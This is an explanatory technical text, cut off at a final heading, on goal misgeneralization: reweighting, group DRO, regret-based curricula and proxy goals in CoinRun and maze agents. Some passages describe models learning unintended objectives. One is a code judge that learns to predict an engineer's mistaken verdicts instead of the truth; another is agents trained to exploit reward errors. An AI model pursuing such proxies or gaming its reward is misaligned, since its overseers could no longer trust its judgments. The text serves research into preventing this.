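If the intended rule erred on 20% of examples, the weight would have to exceed 6. As $e$ approaches 50%, the threshold approaches 24. Full balance is therefore a safe choice for a developer who doesn't know how well the model can detect the intended feature, because training then favours the intended rule over the proxy as long as the intended rule is right more than half the time.

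A loss that scores confidence gives another reason to go beyond the minimum. Suppose the model sees only what each feature indicates. At full balance, the proxy provides no evidence about the answer, and the best model ignores it. At a weight of 6, the proxy still favours the answer it indicates by 4 to 1, while the intended feature favours its own by 19 to 1. When they conflict, the best model gives the intended answer with only 83% confidence. If the bird is half hidden and the intended feature gives odds of only 3 to 1, the best model gives the answer the background indicates.

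Heavier weights also make the trained model depend more on a few examples, so intermediate weights are often best. Kimura and Hino describe one way to get them, which is to raise each weight to a power $\lambda$ between 0 and 1. With $\lambda=1/2$, a counterexample counts 4.9 times as much as a majority example instead of 24 times. The proxy rule's weighted error is then 17%, still well above the intended rule's 5%.

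Holstege and colleagues derive the best compromise for a simple regression problem. Two groups have the same slopes but different intercepts, $a_0$ and $a_1$, and the minority's share is $s_{\text{train}}$ in training and $s_{\text{target}}$ under the target. For a large but finite dataset, the weights should give the minority a share of approximately

$$s^{*}=\frac{s_{\text{target}}+\kappa\,s_{\text{train}}}{1+\kappa},\qquad \kappa=\frac{\sigma^{2}(d+1)}{n\,(a_1-a_0)^{2}\,s_{\text{train}}(1-s_{\text{train}})}$$

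where $\sigma^2$ is the variance of the noise, $d$ the number of features and $n$ the number of examples. Take a 4% minority, a 50% target, ten features, and a noise variance and intercept gap of 1. With 1,000 examples, the best share is about 40%, and with 10,000 it is about 49%. When Holstege and colleagues optimised the weights of five existing methods on three datasets, the measure they were optimising improved significantly (at the 10% level) in 12 of the 15 cases, by up to 5.6 percentage points.

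Stromberg and colleagues, however, find that the best weight can be larger than full balance. In one of their simulated problems, the majority class was four times the size of the minority class, with five examples per feature. Full balance would be a weight of 4, but a weight of 7 minimised the error of the worse class. The two results are compatible because they concern different models and different goals. Holstege and colleagues minimise the average loss under the target and can accept a somewhat higher loss in the minority. Stromberg and colleagues minimise only the error of the worse class, and in their problem the classifier still favours the majority at a weight of 4.

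No single weight is best in every case, so developers usually have to tune it on held-out data. Those data need the same correction, since an unweighted average would again favour the proxy rule. When Idrissi and colleagues chose between models by average validation accuracy instead of worst-group accuracy, worst-group accuracy fell by 10 to 24 points, depending on the training method. In their experiments, group labels mattered more for choosing a model than for training it.

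### Weights that follow the highest loss

Fixed weights require the developer to choose a target in advance. *Group distributionally robust optimisation* (group DRO) instead looks for the model whose worst group does best. In the version that Sagawa and colleagues developed in 2019, the objective is

$$\min_{\theta}\;\max_{g}\;L_g(\theta)\;=\;\min_{\theta}\;\max_{q}\;\sum_{g}q_g\,L_g(\theta)$$

where $L_g$ is the average loss in group $g$, and the shares $q_g$ are non-negative and add up to 1. The two sides are equal because the most damaging mixture of groups puts all its weight on the worst one. Kimura and Hino describe this kind of method as importance weighting without a specified target.

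The algorithm adjusts the shares and the model together. It starts with equal shares and repeats these steps:

1. Pick a group $g$ at random, and then an example from it.
2. Compute the model's loss $\ell$ on that example and multiply $q_g$ by $e^{\eta\ell}$, where $\eta$ is a small step size.
3. Rescale all the shares so that they add up to 1.
4. Update the model to reduce its loss on the example, with a step proportional to $q_g$.

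Suppose the model follows the proxy rule, each mistake has a loss of 1, and $\eta=0.1$. After ten draws from each group, the multiplier for each minority group has grown to $e^{1}\approx2.7$, while the majority multipliers are still 1. After rescaling, each minority group's share has risen from 25% to 37%, and each majority group's has fallen to 13%. Updates on counterexamples are now nearly three times as large as those on other examples, which pushes the model towards the intended feature.

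Once the model follows the intended rule, the average loss is 0.05 in every group, so the shares stay roughly constant. If the minority shares grew so large that the model began to treat the proxy as evidence for the opposite label, losses in the majority groups would rise and weight would shift back to them.

This flexibility helps when some groups are harder than others, because equal weights don't guarantee equal losses. The next table gives worst-group accuracy, in per cent, from two sets of experiments. In CelebA, a dataset of face photographs, the task is to recognise blond hair and the proxy is gender. In MultiNLI, the model judges whether one sentence contradicts another, and the proxy is a negation word such as "never".

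| Dataset | Experiments by | Plain training | Balanced sampling | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | Sagawa and colleagues | 63.7 | 88.0 | 91.4 |
| Waterbirds | Idrissi and colleagues | 85.5 | 87.6 | 87.1 |
| CelebA | Sagawa and colleagues | 47.8 | 83.3 | 88.9 |
| CelebA | Idrissi and colleagues | 79.7 | 84.3 | 86.9 |
| MultiNLI | Sagawa and colleagues | 66.4 | 64.8 | 77.7 |
| MultiNLI | Idrissi and colleagues | 67.6 | 69.6 | 78.0 |

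Group DRO clearly outperforms balanced sampling only on MultiNLI, where it did so in both experiments. Only about 7% of the training pairs contain negation words, but balancing the six groups gives those pairs half the total weight, whereas group DRO shifts weight only as far as the groups' losses require. Sagawa and colleagues suspect that balanced sampling overemphasised the rarest group at the expense of the others.

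On the image datasets, the gap between plain training and the other methods is much smaller in the later experiments. Idrissi and colleagues tried 50 combinations of settings for each method, including different batch sizes, which may explain much of the smaller gap. Their plain training still benefited from group labels, because they selected the best model by worst-group accuracy. The 24-point gain from balanced sampling on Waterbirds in the earlier experiments therefore probably overstates what balancing adds to a well-tuned model.

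A developer who runs group DRO once and reuses the final shares as fixed weights may not get the same result with a neural network. Sagawa and colleagues prove that suitable fixed weights exist when the loss is convex (bowl-shaped, as in linear models), but the proof doesn't apply to neural networks, whose losses are non-convex. Their counterexample is a model with one adjustable parameter and two data points. A compromise setting gives a loss of at most 0.6 on either point. Under any fixed weights, however, one of two lopsided settings has a lower weighted loss than the compromise, and each of those settings has a loss of 1.0 on one of the points.

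Small groups are also difficult because a low loss on 20 training examples is weak evidence of a low loss on new examples from the same group. Sagawa and colleagues therefore add $C/\sqrt{n_g}$ to each group's loss, where $n_g$ is the size of the group and $C$ is a constant that the developer tunes. This gives extra weight to small groups. In one Waterbirds experiment, the adjustment raised worst-group accuracy from 84.6% to 90.5% but lowered average accuracy from 96.6% to 93.7%.

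### Models that must trade errors

The calculations above all compare rules that make mistakes. Byrd and Lipton (2019), in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, give the example of fitting a straight line to points that lie on a curve. The line must miss some points, and the weights determine which misses count the most. The choice between the two rules in the 1,000-example dataset works the same way.

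A network with enough parameters to fit every training example can follow the proxy and memorise the 40 exceptions, or follow the intended feature and memorise the 50 examples on which that feature misleads it. Both networks make no training errors, so their weighted error is zero even with a weight of 12.5. Group DRO can't separate them either, since the worst group's training error is also zero in both. The weighted loss is a correct estimate of the loss under the target for any model fixed in advance, but it can't determine which of these two networks training will produce.

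## Can reweighting help if the proxy never fails in the training data?

If a proxy gives the right answer on every training example, the intended rule can at best match its training score, however the examples are weighted. What the network learns then depends on its design, its training history and chance, though developers can sometimes influence this by choosing which examples to train on.

### Why the weights cancel out

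Suppose two rules, $f$ and $g$, give the same output on all $n$ training examples. Each example then has the same loss under both rules, and so does any weighted sum of the losses:

$$\sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i\,\ell(f(x_i),y_i)=\sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i\,\ell(g(x_i),y_i)\quad\text{for every choice of } w_1,\dots,w_n$$

Subsampling and oversampling can't separate the rules either, because discarding an example gives it a weight of 0 and repeating it three times gives it a weight of 3. Group DRO sets its weights from the groups' losses, which are also the same for both rules. A smooth loss could separate the rules if they gave the same correct answers with different confidence, but it would favour the more confident rule, which might well be the proxy.

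Often the proxy rule fits the training data better than the intended rule does. If we remove the 40 counterexamples from the 1,000-example dataset, the proxy rule makes no errors on the remaining 960 examples, while the intended rule still makes 48. The proxy rule's weighted error is zero under any weights, so reweighting cannot give the intended rule a lower error. At best, it can produce a tie by giving zero weight to the 48 examples the intended rule gets wrong.

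Reweighting can't balance the four groups here, because two are empty and so have no defined importance weight. A developer could set the target shares of the empty groups to zero, but the target would then leave out the cases where the proxy fails.

The same argument applies to game levels. If every training level is non-distinguishing, a policy that is optimal for the proxy in all of them also maximises any weighted total of the true reward. In CoinRun, if the coin is at the right-hand end of every level, playing some levels more often doesn't help, but a developer who can edit the levels can move the coin.

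### Goal-environment ambiguity

Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, prove a more general version. Their main subject is how to train a model to report its beliefs honestly, but one of their lemmas applies to any objective. Let $U$ be the training objective, $\tilde U$ some other objective, and $\mathcal S$ the set of distributions (versions of the environment) available for training. The training environment is *ambiguous* between the two objectives if they have the same optimal policies on every training distribution:

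$$\arg\max_{\pi}\mathbb{E}^{\pi}_{\sigma}[U]=\arg\max_{\pi}\mathbb{E}^{\pi}_{\sigma}[\tilde U]\quad\text{for all }\sigma\in\mathcal S$$

This is slightly stricter than the condition for a non-distinguishing level, where the true goal may also have optimal policies that are not optimal for the proxy. The two objectives *substantially diverge* if, on some distribution, every policy that is optimal for $\tilde U$ does very badly on $U$.

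The lemma concerns a training method that may output any agent whose behaviour is optimal on the training distributions. If the environment is ambiguous between $U$ and a substantially divergent $\tilde U$, the method may output an agent that pursues $\tilde U$ in new situations. The proof constructs such an agent:

1. Take an agent that is optimal for $\tilde U$ on every distribution, including those outside training.
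2. Because of the ambiguity, its behaviour on the training distributions is also optimal for $U$, so the method may output it.
3. Because the objectives diverge, there is a distribution outside training on which the agent is fully capable but does very badly on $U$.

Reweighting changes how often training samples from each distribution in $\mathcal S$, but not which policies are optimal on each one, so the ambiguity remains.

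The argument depends mostly on the assumption that the method may output *any* optimal agent. Real training methods are much more likely to produce some rules than others that fit the data equally well. The lemma rules out a guarantee based only on training performance, but it doesn't give the probability of getting the wrong agent. A developer who wants more assurance has to know something about which rules the training method tends to produce, or bring in more information.

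The information needed to separate the two objectives can be hard to get. Friedl and colleagues describe a model that learns to judge whether code is correct from a human engineer's labels. Even if all the training labels are right, "predict whether the code is correct" and "predict what the engineer would say" fit them equally well. A counterexample would be a piece of code with a flaw too subtle for the engineer to notice, so the engineer can't label it correctly. If the engineer's mistakes enter the training data and follow a pattern the model can learn, the data favor the unintended objective, predicting what the engineer would say. Friedl and colleagues prove that, under some technical conditions, every agent that is optimal on such data predicts the engineer's verdicts.

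### Choosing examples to influence the outcome

Two rules can have the same loss even though one is easier for a network to learn. The choice of examples can therefore affect which rule the network learns, even when it can't change which one has the lower loss.

In *Severing Spurious Correlations with Data Pruning*, Mulchandani and Kim (2025) added a line through the middle of 100 images in one class of CIFAR-10, a dataset of small photographs in ten classes. Those images made up 0.2% of the training set. No other class had the line in training, so no training image contradicted the rule that anything with a line belongs to that class. They then added the line to test images of another class and counted how many the network assigned to the class that had the line in training.

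The network misclassified almost none of the test images when the 100 training images with the line were the easiest to recognise, but nearly all of them when the line was on the hardest. Mulchandani and Kim measured difficulty by a network's error on each image early in training, before they added any lines. When the line was on the easy images, the network relied on it for only the first few passes through the data. This makes sense if networks use the proxy mainly because it reduces the loss that remains on examples where the intended feature is hard to read, like the 48 errors above.

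They found a similar effect in photographs of faces from CelebA. The task was to classify gender, and 10% of the men in the training images wore glasses but none of the women did, so the training data had no counterexample to "glasses mean male". The rule "glasses mean male, otherwise judge by the face" therefore fits the training data at least as well as judging every image by the face, although "glasses mean male, no glasses mean female" fails on 90% of the men. The trained networks did much worse on women with glasses than networks trained only on images without glasses.

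Removing a small number of the hardest images of men with glasses greatly improved accuracy on women with glasses, while removing as many as 97% of the easiest ones had no such effect. Removing a small share of the hardest images in each class also worked, and it didn't require knowing which images contained glasses.

This remedy only suits proxies that are weak or missing from much of the data. In Waterbirds, where the proxy is strong, the images that networks find hardest are mostly the counterexamples, so removing the hardest images overall would discard the most useful data. Mulchandani and Kim instead used group labels and removed hard images only from the groups that follow the correlation. Worst-group accuracy rose from 74.8% with plain training to 90.9%, but Waterbirds contains counterexamples, so we can infer little from this result about a proxy that never fails. In CoinRun, the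 coin is at the end of every training level, so no selection of levels would remove the proxy.

### What breaks the tie

In the yellow-gem maze, an agent's random seed affected which colour channel it came to rely on. Larger experiments show that the network's design and earlier training also matter.

When Brown and Young trained an agent to find a red cross, "go to red things" and "go to crosses" fit the training data equally well. In such cases, agents usually favored shape over color, but not always. The agent trained on a red cross strongly preferred other crosses to other red things, whereas the agent trained on a red diamond strongly preferred red things and had only a weak preference for diamonds. Black was the weakest feature. The maze walls were also black, so an agent that headed for anything black would have spent a lot of time at walls.

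To predict such preferences from the training history, Brown and Young fitted a small model in which each feature has a strength and each pair of features has a degree of overlap. After an agent trains on an object with colour $c$ and shape $s$, the model divides the value of that object between the two features. Starting from zero, the colour's share is

$$\frac{K_{cc}+K_{cs}}{K_{cc}+K_{ss}+2K_{cs}}$$

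where $K_{cc}$ and $K_{ss}$ are the strengths of the colour and the shape, and $K_{cs}$ is their overlap. The fitted strengths are 4.5 for red, 8.9 for crosses and 3.5 for diamonds. The overlap is −0.4 between red and crosses and 0.4 between red and diamonds. For a red cross, this gives about 33% to red and 67% to the shape. For a red diamond, it gives 56% to red and 44% to the shape. The formula thus reproduces the difference between the two agents, although those agents were among the 298 used to fit it.

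Goals from the first of two training stages also persisted through the second. If the two goals shared a feature, that feature became stronger, and the second goal's new feature gained much less value than it otherwise would have. For example, an agent that already heads for red things learns little about rings when its new goal is a red ring. A version of the model that used only the last training stage made much worse predictions than the full model, while a version that ignored the order of the stages did almost as well. Brown and Young trained each agent with only one random seed and used the same network design throughout, so the exact strengths may not carry over to other agents.

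A model's design can affect how much chance influences the rule it learns. *Twin Studies of Factors in OOD Generalization* describes a classification task that a model can solve either by counting or by using a hierarchical rule. LSTMs, an older type of network that reads its input in order, consistently learned the hierarchical rule. Transformers, the type behind most current language models, learned different rules depending on their settings and random seed.

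A network can also learn neither of the rules that its designers had in mind. In one experiment, researchers took two mathematical groups with the same 120 elements but different operations for combining any two elements into a third. The operations agree on 7,920 of the 14,400 ordered pairs, and the researchers trained 100 small networks on only those pairs. About 4 networks then applied the first operation correctly to all pairs, and about 6 applied the second. The other 90 or so got every training pair right but learned neither operation.

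In a larger run with 10,000 networks and two operations on 24 elements, 6.5% of the networks learned one operation and 0.5% learned the other. The networks that learned the more common operation tended to be simpler by two measures of complexity. This fits the idea that networks learn the simpler of two rules that fit the training data equally well, but the researchers found no measure of the operations themselves that always predicted which one more networks would learn.

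The same researchers tested whether a network keeps the intended rule once it has learned it. They trained networks on a random sample of all the pairs for one 120-element operation, which was enough to teach that operation, and then continued training on the ambiguous pairs alone. About 7% of the networks partly lost the operation while still getting every ambiguous pair right. The researchers never reduced the learning rate, which probably made the loss larger than usual, but the result suggests that developers shouldn't count on a rule surviving further training on data that don't require it.

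### Learning more than one rule

If several rules fit the training data, a developer can train a model to learn more than one of them and choose between them later. These methods usually need unlabelled examples from the new setting, because the rules must give different answers for some of the examples. *Diversify and Disambiguate* (Lee, Yao and Finn, 2023) trains one network with several outputs. All the outputs must fit the labelled data, and a penalty discourages them from carrying information about one another on a separate set of unlabelled examples. If that set included some waterbirds on land, one output might learn to classify photographs by the bird and another by the background, and someone would still have to pick the right one.

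*CoinRun* (Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues, 2023) applied a similar idea to the game of the same name, using a proprietary algorithm called ACE. The agent first trained on levels with the coin at the right-hand end. It then explored 50 levels with the coin in random places, without reward information, and saved the images from the first 50 steps of each. ACE compared these images with the rewarded and unrewarded situations from training and produced two candidate reward functions, one for reaching the right-hand end and one for reaching the coin.

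Armstrong and colleagues used the candidates in two ways. A "prudent" agent tried to maximise the average of both. For the other agent, a person chose the correct reward by looking at a typical high-scoring image for each candidate, which supplied one bit of information. This agent then practised with that reward in the new levels for 100,000 steps. The table gives the share of 50,000 new levels in which each agent got the coin.

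| Agent | Extra information | Levels with coin collected |
|---|---|---|
| Always moves right | None | 55.5% |
| Standard training | None | 59.1% |
| ACE, average of both candidates | Unlabelled new levels | 65.4% |
| ACE, one candidate chosen | Unlabelled new levels and one human choice | 71.7% |

The last agent turned back for coins it had passed, unlike the standard agent, so its objective had changed. Some of its advantage may still come from the extra practice in the new levels. It also missed the coin in more than a quarter of them. The method could only work because the new levels were counterexamples, even though nobody had labelled them. If they had been 50 more levels with the coin at the end, the two candidates would have matched everywhere, and the person could not have used the images to choose between them.

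### Asking for help

An agent could instead keep its one ambiguous rule and ask for help when a situation looks unfamiliar. *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor* (Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) tested this in CoinRun. The mentor was a second agent trained on levels with the coin in random places. When the ordinary agent asked for help, the mentor chose the ordinary agent's next action.

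In the simplest versions, the agent asked for help whenever it was unsure which action to take, for example when its preferred action had an unusually low probability. It always collected more coins this way than with no help, even when it rarely asked. But it made most of its requests at the right-hand wall, after it had already run past the coin. Asking at random moments worked significantly better, probably because some of the help then arrived in time. Trinh and colleagues also tried a detector for unusual observations, which did about as well as asking at random when applied to the agent's internal representation of the game.

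To find out how much better the timing could be, Trinh and colleagues trained two controllers directly on the new levels to decide when to ask. One received the game's images and asked 11.4% of the time when the coin was visible and never when it was not. The other received only the agent's internal representation and asked less often when the coin was visible (6.1% of the time) than when it was not (13.4%). It mostly asked near ledges, where coins often were. They suspect that the agent's network doesn't represent the coin at all.

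That may be slightly too strong, since the CoinRun agent that Langosco and colleagues trained missed a visible coin somewhat less often than an invisible one. But if the proxy always works in training, there is little pressure on a network to represent the features that would reveal the proxy's failure. If an agent barely represents the coin, its outputs won't become less certain when the coin moves.

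The extra information here comes from the mentor's actions, and this mentor had learned from the counterexamples that the agent lacked. If the agent can ask for help, developers don't have to find those situations in advance, but someone must know what to do when they come up.

*Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2025) studies the problem in theory, for irreversible mistakes. At each step $t$, the agent sees an input $x_t$ and takes an action $y_t$, and $\mu(x_t,y_t)$ is the chance that no catastrophe follows. The agent tries to maximise the chance of avoiding catastrophe throughout, $\prod_{t}\mu(x_t,y_t)$, and should end up doing nearly as well as a mentor it can ask for help. It uses the mentor's answers and assumes that an action the mentor has called safe for one input is probably also safe for similar inputs.

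Whether that assumption holds depends on how the agent measures similarity. A CoinRun level with the coin halfway along differs by only a few pixels from one with the coin at the end. An agent that compared whole images could easily apply the mentor's advice about the second level to the first and run past the coin.

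## How many counterexamples does a reinforcement learning agent need?

Langosco and colleagues trained CoinRun agents with the coin placed randomly in different percentages of levels. Random placement in just 2% of training levels was enough to make agents miss the coin much less often in tests with random placement than agents that had always found it at the right-hand end. Higher percentages helped more. The researchers didn't try any percentage between 0 and 2%, so an even smaller one might have worked.

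The result in the cheese maze was less encouraging. The researchers placed the cheese at random within a region in the top-right corner, whose size they varied from 1 to 16. Agents did better in fully random mazes as the region grew, but they kept using location as a proxy until the region was quite large. With a five-by-five region, most training mazes are counterexamples to "go to the corner", since the cheese is usually elsewhere in the region, but none is a counterexample to "go to the top-right part of the maze, then look for cheese".

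When Shah and colleagues repeated the CoinRun experiment, a narrow range of positions was enough. They varied the coin's position in training only within the rightmost 20% of the level, and the agent learned to collect coins anywhere. One likely reason for the difference from the mouse experiment is that a CoinRun agent that runs for the end wall will often miss a coin just short of it. A mouse that goes to the top-right region first is already close to the cheese, so it loses little by relying on location.

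### Rare counterexamples and near-optimal policies

Abdel Sadek and colleagues give a theoretical explanation of why an agent can ignore rare counterexamples. They call a level "distinguishing" if it is a counterexample to the proxy. The share of distinguishing levels is $\alpha$ in training and rises to $\beta$ after deployment. The dangerous case is when $\alpha$ is close to 0 and $\beta$ is close to 1.

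Training rarely finds the best policy, so they assume that it may produce any policy whose average return is within some tolerance $\varepsilon$ of the best. Returns lie between 0 and 1. Their first theorem is that if $\alpha\le\varepsilon$, the policies within tolerance include one that pursues the proxy perfectly in every level. This holds because such a policy is optimal in every non-distinguishing level and loses at most 1 in each distinguishing level, so its average return is at most $\alpha$ below the best.

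For example, suppose $\alpha=1\%$, $\varepsilon=0.02$ and $\beta=90\%$, and a perfect policy earns a return of 1 in every level while the proxy policy earns 0 in distinguishing levels. A policy's *regret* in a level is the best possible return in that level minus the policy's return.

| Policy | Average return in training | Average return after deployment | Highest regret in any level |
|---|---|---|---|
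| Perfect | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0 |
| Pursues the true goal a little clumsily | 0.985 | 0.985 | 0.015 |
| Pursues the proxy perfectly | 0.990 | 0.100 | 1 |

Both imperfect policies are within tolerance, and the proxy policy has the higher training return, just as the proxy rule made fewer errors in the 1,000-example dataset.

The second theorem concerns training that minimises regret under the worst possible mix of levels. Write $G^R(\pi;\Lambda)$ for the average regret of policy $\pi$ under the true goal $R$ when the levels come from the mix $\Lambda$. The objective is

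$$\min_{\pi}\;\max_{\Lambda}\;G^{R}(\pi;\Lambda)$$

A perfect policy has no regret under any mix, so the minimum is zero. A policy within $\varepsilon$ of that minimum has a regret of at most $\varepsilon$ under every mix, including the one after deployment. In the table, this bound admits the clumsy policy and rules out the proxy policy, however small $\alpha$ is. The objective resembles group DRO but does not require sorting the levels into groups.

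It also differs from group DRO in comparing the agent's return with the best possible return. Abdel Sadek and colleagues tried training on the levels with the lowest return instead. In one of their mazes, about 80% of the selected levels were unsolvable, for example because walls separated the mouse from the cheese. The agents then did badly even in ordinary levels. An unsolvable level has the lowest possible return but no regret, so selecting for high regret avoids it.

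The guarantee assumes that the training method finds the worst mix exactly. If the mix it finds gives a regret $\delta$ below the worst, the bound weakens from $\varepsilon$ to $\varepsilon+\delta$. The bound can also weaken if the agent sees only part of the level, since there may then be no policy with zero regret everywhere. The first theorem shows only that ordinary training may produce the proxy policy, so finding out how often it does requires experiments.

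### Thresholds in three mazes

Abdel Sadek and colleagues trained agents in three kinds of grid maze, with $\alpha$ ranging from 0.001% to 10%, plus 0% and 100% for comparison. Fixed sampling, the standard method, draws every batch of training levels from the same distribution, so distinguishing levels appear in proportion to $\alpha$.

| Maze | Proxy | Distinguishing levels | Share needed with fixed sampling |
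|---|---|---|---|
| Cheese in the corner | Go to the top-left corner | Cheese in a random place | About 10% |
| Cheese on a dish | Go to the dish | Cheese and dish in separate places | About 1% |
| Keys and chests | Collect more keys than the chests require | Ten keys and three chests, instead of three keys and ten chests | About 10% |

Below these shares, the agents still did well in ordinary levels but pursued the proxy in distinguishing ones.

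Even the smaller shares amount to many levels. Training in the two cheese mazes ran for 200 million steps, with a new batch of 256 levels for each update, or about 1.6 million levels in total. At an $\alpha$ of 1%, roughly 16,000 of these were counterexamples, yet the agent in the corner maze still learned to go to the corner.

Longer training helped a little. In the dish maze, with an $\alpha$ of 0.1%, agents trained with fixed sampling gradually stopped pursuing the dish after the first 200 million steps. This fits the first theorem, since longer training should reduce $\varepsilon$. But at smaller values of $\alpha$, even 1.5 billion steps of fixed sampling did not match what most regret-based methods achieved in 200 million.

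### Why the percentages do not transfer

A developer can't take the 2% from CoinRun, or the 10% from the corner maze, as a rule for another task. One reason is that the cost of pursuing the proxy varies. If the proxy policy loses $c$ on average in each distinguishing level, its shortfall in training is $\alpha c$, and it falls outside the tolerance only if

$$\alpha>\frac{\varepsilon}{c}$$

With $\varepsilon=0.02$, the share of counterexamples has to exceed 2% if pursuing the proxy loses the entire return, and 10% if it loses a fifth of it. In keys and chests, collecting surplus keys often just delays opening a chest, so $c$ may be small. Nobody knows $\varepsilon$ in advance, and it changes with the length of training.

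The format of the agent's input also matters. In the dish maze, Abdel Sadek and colleagues gave the agent the dish's position in six channels and the cheese's position in only one, to make the proxy more attractive. When they used one channel for each, agents were fairly robust even at small values of $\alpha$ with fixed sampling. The 1% threshold therefore depends partly on how the researchers encoded the maze.

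The agent's earlier training may also affect how many counterexamples it needs. Brown and Young found that goals from a first stage of training persist through a second, so an agent that has already learned to go to corners might need more counterexamples than an untrained one.

The share of counterexamples is an incomplete measure because it doesn't capture how varied they are, as the growing cheese region showed. A mouse would probably learn less if the cheese were one step from the corner in ten per cent of levels than if it could be anywhere in those levels.

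### Prioritising levels by regret

If a developer knew which levels were distinguishing, the simplest remedy would be to sample them more often. Raising their share from 0.1% to 10% means weighting each one about 111 times as heavily as the other levels. Regret-based methods search for suitable weights without requiring labeled levels.

The basic technique comes from *Prioritized Level Replay* (2020). It scores each level the agent has visited by how much the agent could still learn there, and it replays high-scoring levels more often. Jiang, Dennis and colleagues (2021), in *Replay-Guided Adversarial Environment Design*, replaced the original score with an estimate of regret and changed which levels the agent trains on. Abdel Sadek and colleagues used this version, which alternates at random between exploring (the first two steps) and training (the last two):

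1. Draw new levels from the training distribution and run the current policy in them, without updating it.
2. Estimate the policy's regret in each level, and keep the levels with the highest estimates in a buffer, which held 4,096 levels in these experiments.
3. Draw levels from the buffer, favouring those with high estimated regret, and train the agent on them.
4. Estimate the regret in those levels again, and let higher-scoring levels replace them if it has fallen.

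*Dreaming in Code for Curriculum Learning in Open-Ended Worlds* (2026), which uses the same technique, gives the probability of drawing level $i$ from the buffer. In slightly different notation, it is

$$P_i=(1-\rho)\,\frac{h(S_i)^{1/T}}{\sum_j h(S_j)^{1/T}}+\rho\,\frac{t-t_i}{\sum_j (t-t_j)}$$

Here $S_i$ is the level's score, $h$ turns scores into priorities, and $T$ controls how strongly the method favours high priorities. Suppose two levels have estimated regrets of 0.8 and 0.2, and $h$ leaves the scores unchanged. The first term then makes the first level four times as likely as the second when $T=1$, and sixteen times as likely when $T=0.5$. In the second term, $t$ is the current time and $t_i$ is when the level last came up. This term brings back levels that the agent hasn't played for a while, whose scores may be out of date.

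Dividing $P_i$ by the level's original probability gives an importance weight that changes as the agent learns. While the mouse heads for the corner, levels with the cheese elsewhere have high regret and tend to fill the buffer. Once the mouse goes for the cheese, its regret in those levels falls and other levels can replace them.

To justify running the policy in new levels without training on the results, Jiang and colleagues treat training as a game between the agent and the selection of levels. Suppose a share $p$ of training uses the highest-regret levels and the rest uses random ones. If returns are between 0 and 1, the agent's worst-case regret at equilibrium can be up to $2(1-p)$ above the lowest possible. With 5% random levels, that is up to 0.1, and only $p=1$ removes the gap. In their experiments with mazes and a car-racing game, agents that skipped training on the random levels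 did better on unfamiliar levels.

This method can only replay counterexamples that happen to turn up. *Evolving Curricula with Regret-Based Environment Design* (Parker-Holder, Jiang and colleagues, 2022) introduced ACCEL, which can also generate new ones. After training on a level, ACCEL makes a few small random changes to it, such as adding or removing a wall. It then runs the policy in the edited level without training on it, and stores that level too if the estimated regret is high, so one counterexample can lead to many related ones.

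ACCEL assumes that similar levels have similar regret. That seems reasonable for two mazes that both have the cheese far from the corner. But if the mouse always goes to the corner, a single edit that moves the cheese out of the corner can raise the regret from zero to almost 1. High regret therefore helps ACCEL produce more counterexamples once it has some, but does little to help it find the first one.

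### Results with prioritised levels

In the corner maze, all the regret-based methods learned to find the cheese when 1% of levels were distinguishing, and some learned with even less. Fixed sampling needed 10%. The regret-based methods trained on distinguishing levels more often than those levels occurred in the underlying distribution, except in one case in keys and chests.

The most robust combination was ACCEL with exact regret values. Agents trained this way avoided the proxy in all three mazes at every positive $\alpha$ tested, down to 0.001%. In the cheese mazes, that share would supply only about 16 new counterexamples in a training run, and ACCEL made many variants of them. Because of the extra evaluation, regret-based runs took roughly twice as long as fixed sampling.

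Agents with good average results could still fail in specific cases. In one test, Abdel Sadek and colleagues kept the walls and the mouse's starting point the same and put the cheese in 122 different places. Agents trained with more advanced methods reached the cheese in more of these places, but some still missed it in particular spots. Each test used only one trained agent per setting, so it is unclear how consistent these failures are.

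Exact regret is also a luxury. In the cheese mazes, the researchers could calculate it from the shortest path to the cheese. In keys and chests, they had a program compare 21,600 possible orders of collecting the objects. For most real tasks nobody can do such a calculation, so they also tested an estimate that needs no knowledge of the task:

$$\text{estimated regret}=\text{highest return so far in this level}-\text{latest average return}$$

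This worked reasonably well in the cheese mazes but failed in keys and chests. When chests are scarce, the mouse is unlikely to get a high return by luck. If it has never opened a chest in a level, its highest and latest returns are both zero, and so is its estimated regret. An unsolvable level would have the same estimate, though the true regret in this one may be large. With this estimate, ACCEL did worse than fixed sampling, probably because its edits produced more of the levels whose estimates were misleadingly high.

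Jiang and colleagues describe a different estimate based on the critic's prediction errors, but warn that it is highly biased because it depends on the agent's current policy, which may be poor. An agent that has never seen how much reward the intended behaviour can earn provides little evidence of how much reward it is missing.

With no distinguishing levels in training ($\alpha=0$), the outcome depended on which edits ACCEL could make. In the main experiments, edits could change the walls and the mouse's starting point but not the position of the cheese, so they couldn't turn an ordinary level into a counterexample, and the agents learned the proxy. In a separate experiment, the last edit moved the cheese to a random place, or changed whether keys or chests were scarce. ACCEL then filled its buffer with distinguishing levels, and the agents avoided the proxy. Reweighting the original levels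 couldn't have achieved this; it depended on the designers choosing edits that could create counterexamples.

Edits that moved the cheese did not always help. When each edited level became distinguishing only with probability $\alpha$, most copies of a counterexample became ordinary levels, and the agents performed worse than with edits that left the cheese in place. When some copies kept their type, performance generally fell between these two results.

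### Correct rewards and reachable levels

Prioritisation depends on the reward being correct in the rare levels. Suppose a programming error gives full reward for reaching the corner even when the cheese is elsewhere. The proxy policy then has no measured regret in those levels, so the method does not prioritise them. An error that rewards some other unintended behaviour could be worse, because an agent that behaves as intended would appear to have high regret in the affected levels. The method would then replay those levels and train the agent to exploit the error. An error that affects one level in a thousand might hardly matter under fixed sampling, but prioritisation could make those levels a large share of training.

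The designers must also be able to produce the distinguishing levels, for instance in a simulator or a learned model of the environment. This is easy when they know that the cheese might move. But Shah and colleagues point out that designers often fail to anticipate the relevant variation, even in image classification, and that many features of the world stay fixed throughout training. For example, the scheduling assistant's designers would have needed a simulator that included pandemics.

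Abdel Sadek and colleagues hope that regret-based training will improve as AI systems do, because a more capable system should be better at finding or constructing rare situations in which an agent fails. This is plausible for the search itself. It is less clear whether better systems would also estimate regret accurately, because that still requires knowing how well the agent could have done.

### Imitation and the habit of repeating actions

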